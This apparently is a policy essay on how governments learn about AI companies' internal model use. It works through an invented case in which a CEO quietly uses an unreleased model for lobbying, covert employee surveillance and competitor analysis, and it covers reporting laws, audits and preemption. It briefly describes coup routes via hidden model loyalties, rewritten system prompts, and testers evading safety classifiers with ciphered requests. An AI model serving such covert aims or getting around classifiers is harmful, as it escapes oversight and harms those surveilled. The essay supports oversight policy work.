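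Stix and colleagues take several possible routes to a coup from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's work. The plotters might use systems with hidden loyalties, or systems that follow illegal orders because their developer specified their behaviour badly. They might also hack automated military equipment to take it over, or develop weapons in secret. These routes are all speculative, but Stix and colleagues' own scenario begins more modestly, with an executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to their company's next model and start using it for personal ends. They may have planned this, or may drift into it from harmless tasks.

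A developer can train a model to refuse illegal orders, which would block some of these routes. But the model would still help with anything lawful, and the training wouldn't help if the company's leaders had a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse. Stix and colleagues also propose "coup evaluations", which would test whether a model can help with a coup and whether it tends to. These tests wouldn't show whether anyone was asking the model to help with one.

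Some safety measures can make it harder to see who is directing a system. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies restrict access to their internal models as the models become more capable. This reduces the number of people who could steal or misuse a model, but also the number who might notice someone else misusing it. The narrowest arrangement they describe gives access only to the chief executive, excluding even the board. They acknowledge that there would be little or no meaningful oversight if only a few leaders had access.

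Directing a model can take very little effort. Companies usually give a model a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before each user's request. An employee able to rewrite it could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest. Stix and colleagues cite a report, seemingly confirmed by an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, that the system prompt of its chatbot Grok 3 at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok's users could notice something odd because it is a public product, but nobody outside the company could do so with an internal model.

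Executives already use AI for their own work. Stix et al. quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing his new workflow as thinking with AI and working with his colleagues. Such use is not improper, but a report covering only engineers would leave out some influential users.

### Two invented cases

Wexcombe is a fictional AI company in San Francisco with $2 billion in annual revenue and offices in New York and Dublin. It has signed the EU Code of Practice and sells an older model in the United States and Europe. On 10 June 2026 it approves a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations for a new model, W7. Training starts in October and finishes on 20 January 2027.

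In case A, Wexcombe never releases W7, but engineers in all three offices use it for AI research from 1 March 2027. W7 designs experiments and writes training code for its successor.

In case B, the engineers do the same, but from 1 May the chief executive also uses W7 for her own projects. Only two assistants know. She has W7 plan a lobbying campaign against a bill to tax data centres, read employees' messages to work out who might leave or complain, and study rivals' patents and job advertisements to predict what they will launch. W7 does all of this well and never disobeys her.

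Suppose that the laws stay as they were in early December 2026 and that Wexcombe tries to comply. Suppose also that it finishes assessing W7's catastrophic risk in February 2027, before its engineers start using the model, and sends the states a summary every quarter. These assumptions are generous, because a company that assessed the risk later or chose a longer schedule would report later.

#### What governments learn in case A

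The European Commission would be the first to hear about W7 or might never hear about it, depending on which reading of the AI Act is correct. Pistillo argues that the Act covers most internal deployment. If so, Wexcombe must notify the Commission by 24 June 2026 if it already plans to let its Dublin engineers use W7. It would then send a Model Report around 1 March 2027, when the engineers start using the model, and the Commission would learn from the report that W7 helps to build other models. On the narrower reading, Wexcombe would not have to send either document. The Commission might still learn of W7 from a Model Report on another product, if Wexcombe planned to use W7 to improve that product.

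Under the federal scheme BIS proposed in 2024, Wexcombe's first notice would have been due on 15 July 2026, more than seven months before the engineers started using W7. BIS would have learned about the training run and who held the model's weights, and later how W7 did in red-team tests. But it would have had to ask what the engineers were using W7 for.

The states would be the last to find out. California and Illinois would receive a summary around the end of March 2027, and New York by 30 April. A careful summary would mention that a new model writes training code, but a brief one might not reveal that W7 exists.

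#### What case B adds

When the chief executive starts her projects on 1 May, every government due a first document about W7 has already received it. The next summaries go to California and Illinois at the end of June and to New York by 30 July. They are based on assessments by a safety team that doesn't know about her projects. Even if the team knew, it would have little reason to include a lobbying plan in an assessment of the risk of mass deaths and billion-dollar losses.

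BIS would have had another chance to ask questions if Wexcombe had been planning a large training run for W7's successor. The company would have listed the run in a notice by 15 July 2027, almost eleven weeks after the chief executive started. BIS could then have asked which executives used W7 and why, though its authority to ask about lobbying was doubtful.

The EU Code could require an update to the Model Report. Kwon and Casper note that the Code lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that can prompt an update, so connecting W7 to the company's message system might qualify. But Wexcombe would decide for itself whether the change was material. An update about W7's new tools could also leave out whose messages W7 was reading, and for whom.

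| Regime | When a government first hears of W7 | What it learns about use in case A | What it learns about the chief executive's use in case B | Does it learn who gave the instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US scheme as proposed in 2024 (never adopted)** | 15 July 2026 | Nothing specific unless BIS asks | Nothing unless BIS asks | Only if BIS asks; it does learn who holds the weights |
| **EU, if the Act covers W7** | 24 June 2026 | A general description in a Model Report, about 1 March 2027 | At most a general phrase | No |
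| **EU, if the Act doesn't cover W7** | Possibly never | Nothing, unless W7 comes up in connection with another product | Nothing | No |
| **California** | About 31 March 2027, if the summary mentions W7 | Whatever the risk summary includes | Probably nothing | No |
| **New York** | By 30 April 2027, if the summary mentions W7 | Whatever the risk summary includes | Probably nothing, unless DIGIT adds questions | No, though registration lists the company's main owners |
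| **Illinois** | About 31 March 2027, if the summary mentions W7 | Whatever the risk summary includes | Probably nothing | No, though registration lists the company's main owners |

In these regimes, the ownership lists and the information about weights come closest to identifying the people in control. Neither would necessarily identify the chief executive, who may own very little of Wexcombe and doesn't need the weights to use W7.

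The questions that Charnock and colleagues want companies to answer would reveal slightly more. A full answer about who has access would include three people in the chief executive's office, and an official might wonder why they needed a research model. But the question about tasks concerns privileged technical work, so the answer could leave out their projects. The paper's examples of prohibited uses are also technical, such as letting a model change its own weights or reach customer data unsupervised, so a company could ban them all without restricting what the chief executive does.

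### Could the existing laws reach case B?

A lawyer could reasonably argue that California's law reaches part of case B. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's "use" of a frontier model. A company acts through its officers, so the chief executive's use of W7 is arguably Wexcombe's use, whether or not the safety team knows about it.

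Suppose she tells W7 to find out what a rival will launch next, then leaves a thousand agents on the task for a week. They break into the rival's network and steal designs worth $1.2 billion. She gave the order but didn't meaningfully supervise the theft, so the theft could well fit the definition. After the attack on Hugging Face, Wexcombe could hardly call this risk unforeseeable. An honest assessment of internal use should therefore consider what agents might do when executives give them broad orders.

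However, this argument depends on the lack of supervision and would probably fail if she had approved each step of the theft. In case B, W7 studies rivals using only patents and job advertisements, so there is no theft to assess. Planning an ordinary lobbying campaign is also lawful, and American employers can often lawfully read messages on company systems. Even if the argument succeeded, Wexcombe could write in its summary that its agents might attack other companies during market research, without mentioning who ordered the research.

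California bans false statements about catastrophic risk. If Wexcombe wrote that only engineers used W7, it would struggle to claim good faith, because its chief executive would know this was untrue. But the state would still have to show that the three extra users had some bearing on catastrophic risk.

The EU Code's Measure 7.1 covers more because it isn't limited to catastrophic risk, and the technical uses it mentions are only examples. Pistillo's account of internal deployment includes work in human resources and legal departments as well as research. On this reading, a complete Model Report on W7 should mention lobbying and staff monitoring if the chief executive already expects to use W7 for them.

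The Code also lists harmful manipulation, including manipulation of important decision-makers, among the systemic risks that signatories must assess. If W7 designed a deceptive campaign around the personal weaknesses of individual legislators, Wexcombe should treat that as more than ordinary business use. None of the three state laws covers political influence as directly.

But Wexcombe could truthfully describe the chief executive's projects in its Model Report as "business planning and personnel management", and Measure 7.1 doesn't require the company to say who uses the model. A campaign that gives legislators accurate arguments is not manipulation, even if an AI system wrote all of them. And none of these rules apply if W7 is outside the Act's scope.

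The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to covering the staff monitoring, because they apply to some systems that monitor workers and require employers to inform the workers affected. Once these postponed rules apply, Wexcombe might have to tell its Dublin employees about the monitoring. The notice would go to the employees and their representatives, not to the Commission, and wouldn't cover the lobbying or the research on rivals.

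The internal-use summaries cover only the risk of certain harms, so covering lawful conduct would require a different kind of rule. New York's ownership rule requires a private company to name its main owners whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing. A similar rule could require AI companies to report who can give instructions to their most capable models, whatever the instructions are.

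### The case against requiring disclosure

The simplest objection is that the government should not be asking. Companies hire consultants to plan lobbying campaigns and buy software to study their competitors, and they don't normally have to explain this to a safety agency. If the chief executive's projects are lawful, it is not obvious why using W7 for them should require an explanation.

A report on who directs a company's most capable models, and to what ends, would also contain valuable business secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that describing how a company uses its models could show competitors entirely new uses. Executives' projects may be even more sensitive than engineers', since they can include acquisitions, negotiations and lawsuits. Kwon and Casper write that foreign governments may target internal models. A list of the people who direct those models would help a spy choose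 whom to bribe or hack.

Employees have their own reasons to object. People tell AI systems about their health, their pay and their problems with managers. If a company had to hand over its records of what each person told a model to do, officials could learn which employees were organising a union or preparing a complaint. Employees might then avoid using the model for anything personal or to raise concerns about the company.

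The most serious objection is that officials could misuse what they learn. The officials reading Wexcombe's report might support the bill it is lobbying against, and they could warn their allies about the campaign or punish the company for it. A company that expected this might stay out of politics, even when it had a good argument.

Officials might also want the model for themselves. A government leader who knew which company had the most capable system, and which few people could command it, would know whom to pressure for access. A coup could come from within a government as well as from a company, and Stix and colleagues think the danger would be particularly acute if a country's armed forces and security agencies relied heavily on AI. They nevertheless suggest that in high-stakes cases a government agency might review, and even veto, some decisions about who can use an internal model.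 This could stop a reckless executive, but it would also give the agency influence over the model.

### Replies to the objections

The comparison with consultants is less convincing when a company has a much better system than anyone else. Competitors and campaign groups can hire consultants too, and a consultant can refuse a job or talk about it afterwards, but only Wexcombe can use W7. This argument depends on how far ahead W7 is, so it supports a reporting duty for unreleased models with a substantial lead, not for every chatbot an executive uses.

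Much of the worry about business secrets concerns detail that a report doesn't need. Wexcombe could state that the chief executive's office uses W7 for public policy, personnel and competitor analysis, and leave out the plans themselves. Rivals would learn little from this even if it leaked. California already keeps its internal-use summaries confidential, and Kwon and Casper note that regulators handle confidential information in banking, nuclear power and medicines. They concede that more detailed access is complicated to arrange, because it needs secure facilities and expert staff.

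Charnock and colleagues also argue that developers have an interest in identifying worrying uses, because they can then fix problems before they grow. This argument works well for an unsafe model, which nobody at the company wants, but not in case B, where the person with the most power to fix the problem is causing it.

Privacy is a good reason not to give the government a record of everyone's instructions. A report could instead give the number of users in each role, and name only the few people who can command a model without anyone else's approval or turn off its logs. People with that much power have a weaker claim to anonymity. In case B, disclosure would also help protect employees' privacy, because W7 is reading their messages without their knowledge.

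Misuse by officials is harder to prevent, and keeping the reports confidential adds to the problem because the public can't see how officials use them. The law could forbid officials to use the reports for any purpose other than the one it states, and it could let companies leave out their political aims. It could also require each report to go to two bodies that answer to different people, such as an agency and a legislative committee with members from both parties. An official who tried to exploit a report would then know that others had read it.

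These safeguards might not stop a determined government. But such a government can already find the company's chief executive without a report, and may learn about the model through private conversations that leave no record. It would learn little more from a short report, while other officials could use the report to notice that control had become unusually concentrated. The objection is much stronger against the power to veto access, which would give the government some control over the model as well as information about it.

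A reporting duty designed around these objections could be quite small. Every quarter, a company would list each group of people who can instruct its unreleased models, including executives and directors. For each group, the company would briefly state the group's purpose and name someone outside the group who checks the logs. A board member who doesn't report to the chief executive would sign the report.

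In case B, Wexcombe would have to file such a report after the end of June 2027. The chief executive could tell the board member about her projects, stop them before the quarter ended, or hide them and make the company's report false. Kwon and Casper mention personal liability as a possible penalty for executives who knowingly misrepresent how their companies use internal models. Under present laws, the chief executive can continue her projects without telling anyone outside her office and probably without making any of Wexcombe's filings false.

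The signature would provide little assurance if the board member never looked at the logs or owed the job to the chief executive. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow from the controls on nuclear weapons, which prevent anyone from acting alone. If Wexcombe had required two people from different departments to approve each new use of W7, the chief executive would have needed someone else's agreement before 1 May. The report could then have named both approvers.

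## Can a government check what it is told?

A board member's signature might make a report more trustworthy, but the report would still be the company's own account, like almost everything else these laws collect. The developer calculates its own training compute, assesses its own risks, summarises the assessment, and decides whether an incident was serious enough to report. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, but transparency is only useful if someone can tell when a company's account is wrong.

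The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. The American states have to rely mostly on fines, employees and outside experts.

### What a false or missing report costs

A large frontier developer violates California's SB 53 if it doesn't file or publish a required document, doesn't report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own framework. It also violates the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company that skipped all four quarterly summaries in a year could therefore owe up to $4 million.

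SB 53's penalty clause doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers. A laboratory with no revenue must report incidents and must not lie about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for lying, so the attorney general would have to use another law.

For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the leading developers, it is a much smaller share. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

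Amendments in September 2025 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025). Business groups still called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation. Since the amount depends on severity, a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a late form.

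New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.95 billion for a company with revenue of $65 billion. Article 101 of the AI Act also lets the Commission fine a developer for an incorrect or incomplete answer to a formal request, even if the developer was only careless. The Defense Production Act, which BIS used for its 2024 survey, caps the fine for wilfully refusing to answer at $10,000 but also allows up to a year in prison, which an executive might worry about more than a fine the company would pay.

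California's older laws could cost companies more than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* began the November lawsuit against OpenAI under those laws. It alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, which would resemble a violation of SB 53 if those policies were part of the company's framework.

The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of the 80 or so losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a misleading statement as a separate violation for every person it reached. If a million people had been misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion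 per defendant. Bonta has also asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project claimed OpenAI hadn't put in place the safeguards its framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

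OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model has both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in its safety report on the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

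The framework is public, so a court could read it and decide what it means. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not breaches of a framework. An honest misreading therefore wouldn't excuse missing safeguards, though it might reduce the fine.

If OpenAI's reading is right, the state would have to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. The company said it had no definitive test for this ability and had relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but the state would need to examine or repeat the tests to refute it.

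The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. As of early December 2026, no official outcome appears to be public.

The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and published a safety report on it. If OpenAI had only used the model internally, it would not have had to publish a transparency report, and outsiders would have had nothing to compare with the framework. A company could break a promise about internal use for months before anyone outside knew the model existed.

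### Employees who report their employer

Employees are the people most likely to notice a false report about internal deployment. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

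If the company punishes a covered employee for making a report, the employee can sue. The National Law Review contrasts this with the rest of SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can award legal fees and order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

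Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give an employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports his office has reviewed.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The September amendments removed contractors. An earlier version referred simply to employees, but the final text covers only those with responsibility for safety risks.

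The narrow definition is a much bigger problem for finding out who directs a model than for checking an internal-use summary. The people who assess the risks in that summary are covered, and they know what the company left out. But an engineer who saw a strange instruction in the logs might not be covered, and neither would the two assistants who know about the Wexcombe chief executive's projects.

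Another California law protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. Business groups argued that such laws were enough, and that tying protection to illegal acts gives companies clear rules. But an employee may see a serious danger before anyone has broken a law. The Wexcombe chief executive's projects were probably lawful, so an assistant who reported them might have no protection under either law. A reporting duty would also give more employees legal protection. For example, if a company had to report who directs its most capable models, an employee who knew the report was false could disclose that violation.

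New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law covers more people than SB 53 does. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. Whistleblowers can use the AI Office's reporting channel, but if a model is outside the Act's scope, there may be no infringement to report.

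When Bonta sued OpenAI, his office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reports. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. An employee could tell investigators about documents they might not otherwise know to request.

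### What an auditor would see

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the bill's history on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site. The auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its safety protocol and sent the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing the audit. Legislators removed the requirement in September 2025.

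In Illinois, annual audits and the framework requirement both begin in 2028, so an auditor would naturally judge a company against its own framework. If the company promises in its framework to assess internal use every quarter, the auditor could ask for the four assessments, check their dates, and compare them with the summaries the company sent to the state. This would be considerably better than having a state official read only the summaries. But if the company promises an assessment only "where appropriate", the auditor could find that it had complied even though it had assessed little of its internal use.

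An auditor also needs to know which models to look at. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning from Brundage and others that unannounced internal deployments could account for a disproportionate share of a developer's risk. An auditor who starts from the company's list of released products would miss these deployments.

Even full access to the logs might not reveal who directs a model, if the auditor only takes a random sample. Suppose Wexcombe's staff use W7 in ten million sessions a year, and the chief executive's office accounts for 1,000 of them. If an auditor reads 1,000 sessions at random, the chance of seeing at least one of hers is:

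1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.095, or about 10%

If the auditor instead asked for every session from senior executives' accounts, the projects would be easy to find, unless the chief executive could delete the logs or use an account that isn't logged. What the auditor is allowed to request therefore matters more than how many sessions it reads.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 proposed letting private organisations approved by the attorney general certify AI models and giving participating developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. These measures could produce better auditors, but neither bill as introduced required a frontier developer to show an auditor how it used its models internally.

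CBS News reported that the leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Donald Trump in late September, committing them to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for an external auditor. Because the accord isn't legally enforceable, a company could limit what the auditor sees or end the arrangement.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

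An annual audit can miss a model that the company starts using and changes several times between visits. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company but is employed by an outside organisation, could follow these changes as they happen. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

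An evaluator with the employee-level access that Anthropic has planned could check much of what a company tells a government about ordinary research use. The evaluator could see which model the engineers used in a given week, ask how closely they reviewed its work, and notice a new model running before the company reported it.

The same access would not be enough in the Wexcombe example, because most employees don't know about the chief executive's projects either. An evaluator would need to read every account's logs, including hers, without asking her permission. The promises also came from the companies, and the state laws don't require anyone to send evaluators' findings to a government. An evaluator who found something alarming might be free to tell Cal OES, or might have signed an agreement with the company not to.

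### Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best existing example of an outside check on a company's account of itself. Charnock and colleagues note that, for a review of its report on sabotage risks, Anthropic shared "pre-existing internal materials" and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. Documents written before anyone planned a review are particularly useful because the company couldn't have tailored them to the reviewer. Such a reviewer can also disagree publicly, as METR did when it criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

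These reviews can show whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions, but not easily whether the evidence is complete, because Anthropic chose what to share.

Governments have also run some direct tests. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Government testers found ways around them, including requests written in cipher, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Such a test is much better evidence than a company's statement that its filters work, but it measures only the filters, and a "helpful-only" model used internally may not have any.

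Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, so a government could get records of computing clusters from those companies rather than from the developer. An official could then check the cloud company's invoices for computing that the developer's reports do not account for. The 2024 federal proposal would have allowed a similar check, but using the developer's own figures.

A developer's cloud-computing invoices would be hard to falsify without the cloud company's help, and they might reveal a large training run or a big expansion of internal use. They wouldn't reveal small uses, such as a chief executive using a model for a lobbying campaign. That might take a few thousand chip-hours, far less than the ordinary error in an estimate of computing use based on invoices. Developers that own their chips have no such invoices, so an official might have to rely on electricity bills or chip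 makers' sales records, which are less precise.

### Who would do the checking

Cal OES would need a fairly small budget for its duties under SB 53. Before the law passed, legislative analysts estimated that receiving the summaries, reviewing incident reports and writing an annual report might cost the agency a few million dollars a year, plus possibly significant set-up costs. They expected the Department of Technology to spend perhaps several hundred thousand dollars a year on its review of definitions. If the state's Department of Justice hired staff to enforce the law, the analysts expected that to cost at least a few hundred thousand dollars.

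These figures were estimates rather than budgets, and they predate the attack on Hugging Face. The Department of Justice estimate now looks low, since a single lawsuit against a company with OpenAI's resources could easily cost more.

In New York, DFS has $10.4 million to implement the RAISE Act, but its new AI office made its first full-time appointment only in September 2026. DFS has useful experience examining the confidential records of banks and insurers, though a bank's loan book is very different from the logs of thousands of AI agents. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists. That is probably the largest of these teams, but only some of its staff supervise models, because the office also works on research funding and other AI policy.

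The number of staff may matter less than it seems. METR's test of Anthropic's internal monitoring took one person three weeks. Doing the same at five companies every quarter would take 60 person-weeks a year, which two full-time specialists could manage. A budget of a few million dollars could pay for that.

The agency would still have to compete with the companies for people with the right skills. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, one writer has joined Cal OES, but another is now at Anthropic and an adviser is at OpenAI.

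The agency would also need to store the information it collected securely. Business groups warned legislators that criminals and foreign governments would try to steal the internal-use summaries from Cal OES. More informative reports would be more attractive targets, so the agency would have to spend some of its budget on security before it could ask companies for much more detail.

The more basic problem is that SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to test a company's monitoring or inspect its logs. Even with two excellent specialists, it could do either only at companies that agreed to let them in.

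## Can these duties survive legal challenge and federal preemption?

A developer can ask a court to strike down a reporting duty, usually by arguing that the state is forcing it to speak. It can also lobby Congress to replace the state laws with a federal one. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have sued over the California, New York or Illinois reporting laws, but Congress has been considering a replacement since June.

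### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and it protects companies too. Courts are fairly lenient about ordinary commercial disclosure requirements. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that clients might still owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

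Courts review a reporting law more strictly when the information it requires is a matter of opinion or has little to do with selling anything. Under the strictest test, which few laws pass, the state must have a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive rule would serve it.

The two most important decisions for California came in 2024 from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social media companies report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state published the reports. The court held that the reporting requirement probably forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects, applied the strictest test, and found that the law would probably fail it.

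*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law on children's online safety. Before offering a new feature, a company had to write an assessment of how the feature might harm children, including by showing them harmful content, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The court again applied the strictest test and found the requirement probably unconstitutional.

Like these laws, SB 53 makes companies write about risk. A developer could argue that the chance of an AI catastrophe is a contested prediction, and that California is making the developer take a side. California could reply that SB 53 is about deaths, theft and sabotage, not about content that officials dislike. The reports SB 53 requires are much closer to the plans that chemical plant owners must file, describing the accidents their plants could cause, than to a report on hate speech.

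California's reply is stronger for internal use than for released models. A released model that helps someone build a weapon does so in words, so a court might compare that risk to the harmful content in *NetChoice*. The typical internal risk is an action, such as an agent changing code, disabling a monitor or breaking into another company's servers.

SB 53's vagueness also makes it easier for California to defend in court. In *X Corp.*, the court suggested that the state could have asked a platform whether it moderated certain categories of content without making it define them publicly. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches each topic but lets it choose its own thresholds, which makes the reports less informative.

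More informative reports would not necessarily be harder to defend, though. The number of people who can use a model and the share of code changes that engineers review are facts, while a risk assessment is largely opinion. If New York's DIGIT required more facts instead of longer assessments, it might learn more and have a stronger case in court. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but judges there would probably consider them.

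### Is a confidential filing safer than a published one?

A confidential internal-use summary seems safer from legal challenge than a published framework. The company doesn't have to tell its customers anything, and governments routinely collect confidential information from taxpayers and banks. The reports in *X Corp.* were public, so that decision is easier to distinguish.

The assessments in *NetChoice* were confidential, but the court said the First Amendment still applied to them. It cited *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to confidentially report their major donors' names to the attorney general. California had accidentally posted many of the filings online and had rarely used them to start investigations.

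Cal OES has no duty to review the internal-use summaries. If California collects this sensitive information and doesn't read it, the state will struggle to show that it needs the information. Cal OES would have a stronger case if it could show that staff read each summary and followed up on the worrying ones.

Secrecy also makes the lenient test harder to invoke, because courts developed that test for information that helps consumers, and consumers never see a confidential filing. But a court applying a stricter test would ask whether the state could have used a less restrictive method, and a confidential filing is less restrictive than publication. On balance, the internal-use summary is probably somewhat safer than the framework, but by less than its confidentiality suggests.

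Companies could also challenge a duty to report who directs a model and for what purposes. If Wexcombe had to reveal that its chief executive was using W7 to plan a lobbying campaign, it could argue that the state was prying into its political activity, as in the donor case. Political activity isn't immune from disclosure, however. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law requiring lobbyists to register and disclose their spending. Still, a rule that required companies to report who controls a model and give a general description of those people's work would be much easier to defend than one that required them to report those people's plans.

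### The lawsuits so far

Several things may explain why nobody has sued over the frontier reporting laws. Leading developers already publish much of what SB 53 requires, and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. A company can also wait until a state tries to fine it and then raise the First Amendment as a defence. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, so it may not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional.

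In December 2025 xAI sued California over another state AI law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The ruling is mildly encouraging for the reporting laws, since AB 2013 requires publication while SB 53's summaries are confidential, but it is only one trial judge's preliminary decision.

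xAI and the Justice Department also sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring. Colorado replaced the Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A lawsuit can therefore weaken a state law without a judgment.

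### What the December 2025 order has done

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides, or *preempts*, conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws explicitly, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, but a president can't preempt them just by signing an order.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

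On 20 March 2026, the administration followed the order by asking Congress to legislate a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's would be invalid where they conflict with a "federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

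Even if the commission has that power, its argument doesn't fit the reporting laws well. The commission polices deceptive business practices, and a company that truthfully tells Cal OES about its internal models isn't deceiving anyone.

The Justice Department could instead argue that the states are regulating business in other states. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that California's law, unlike New York's, has no express territorial limit, though California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on how farmers in other states raise pigs, but those rules applied to pork sold in California. An internal-use summary can cover a model that runs in Texas and has no users in California, so the argument would be stronger there.

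The administration has had more success with persuasion. In February it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

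### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes sections requiring large developers to publish a framework, obtain a form of outside audit and not punish whistleblowers. The framework would have covered catastrophic risk from internal use, according to ArcaMax.

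The draft would also have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the block covered what a developer does before deployment, while states could still regulate how people use AI. Since the state laws don't count internal use as deployment, the preemption would have been broadest for internal use, which outsiders know the least about.

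In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful overall.

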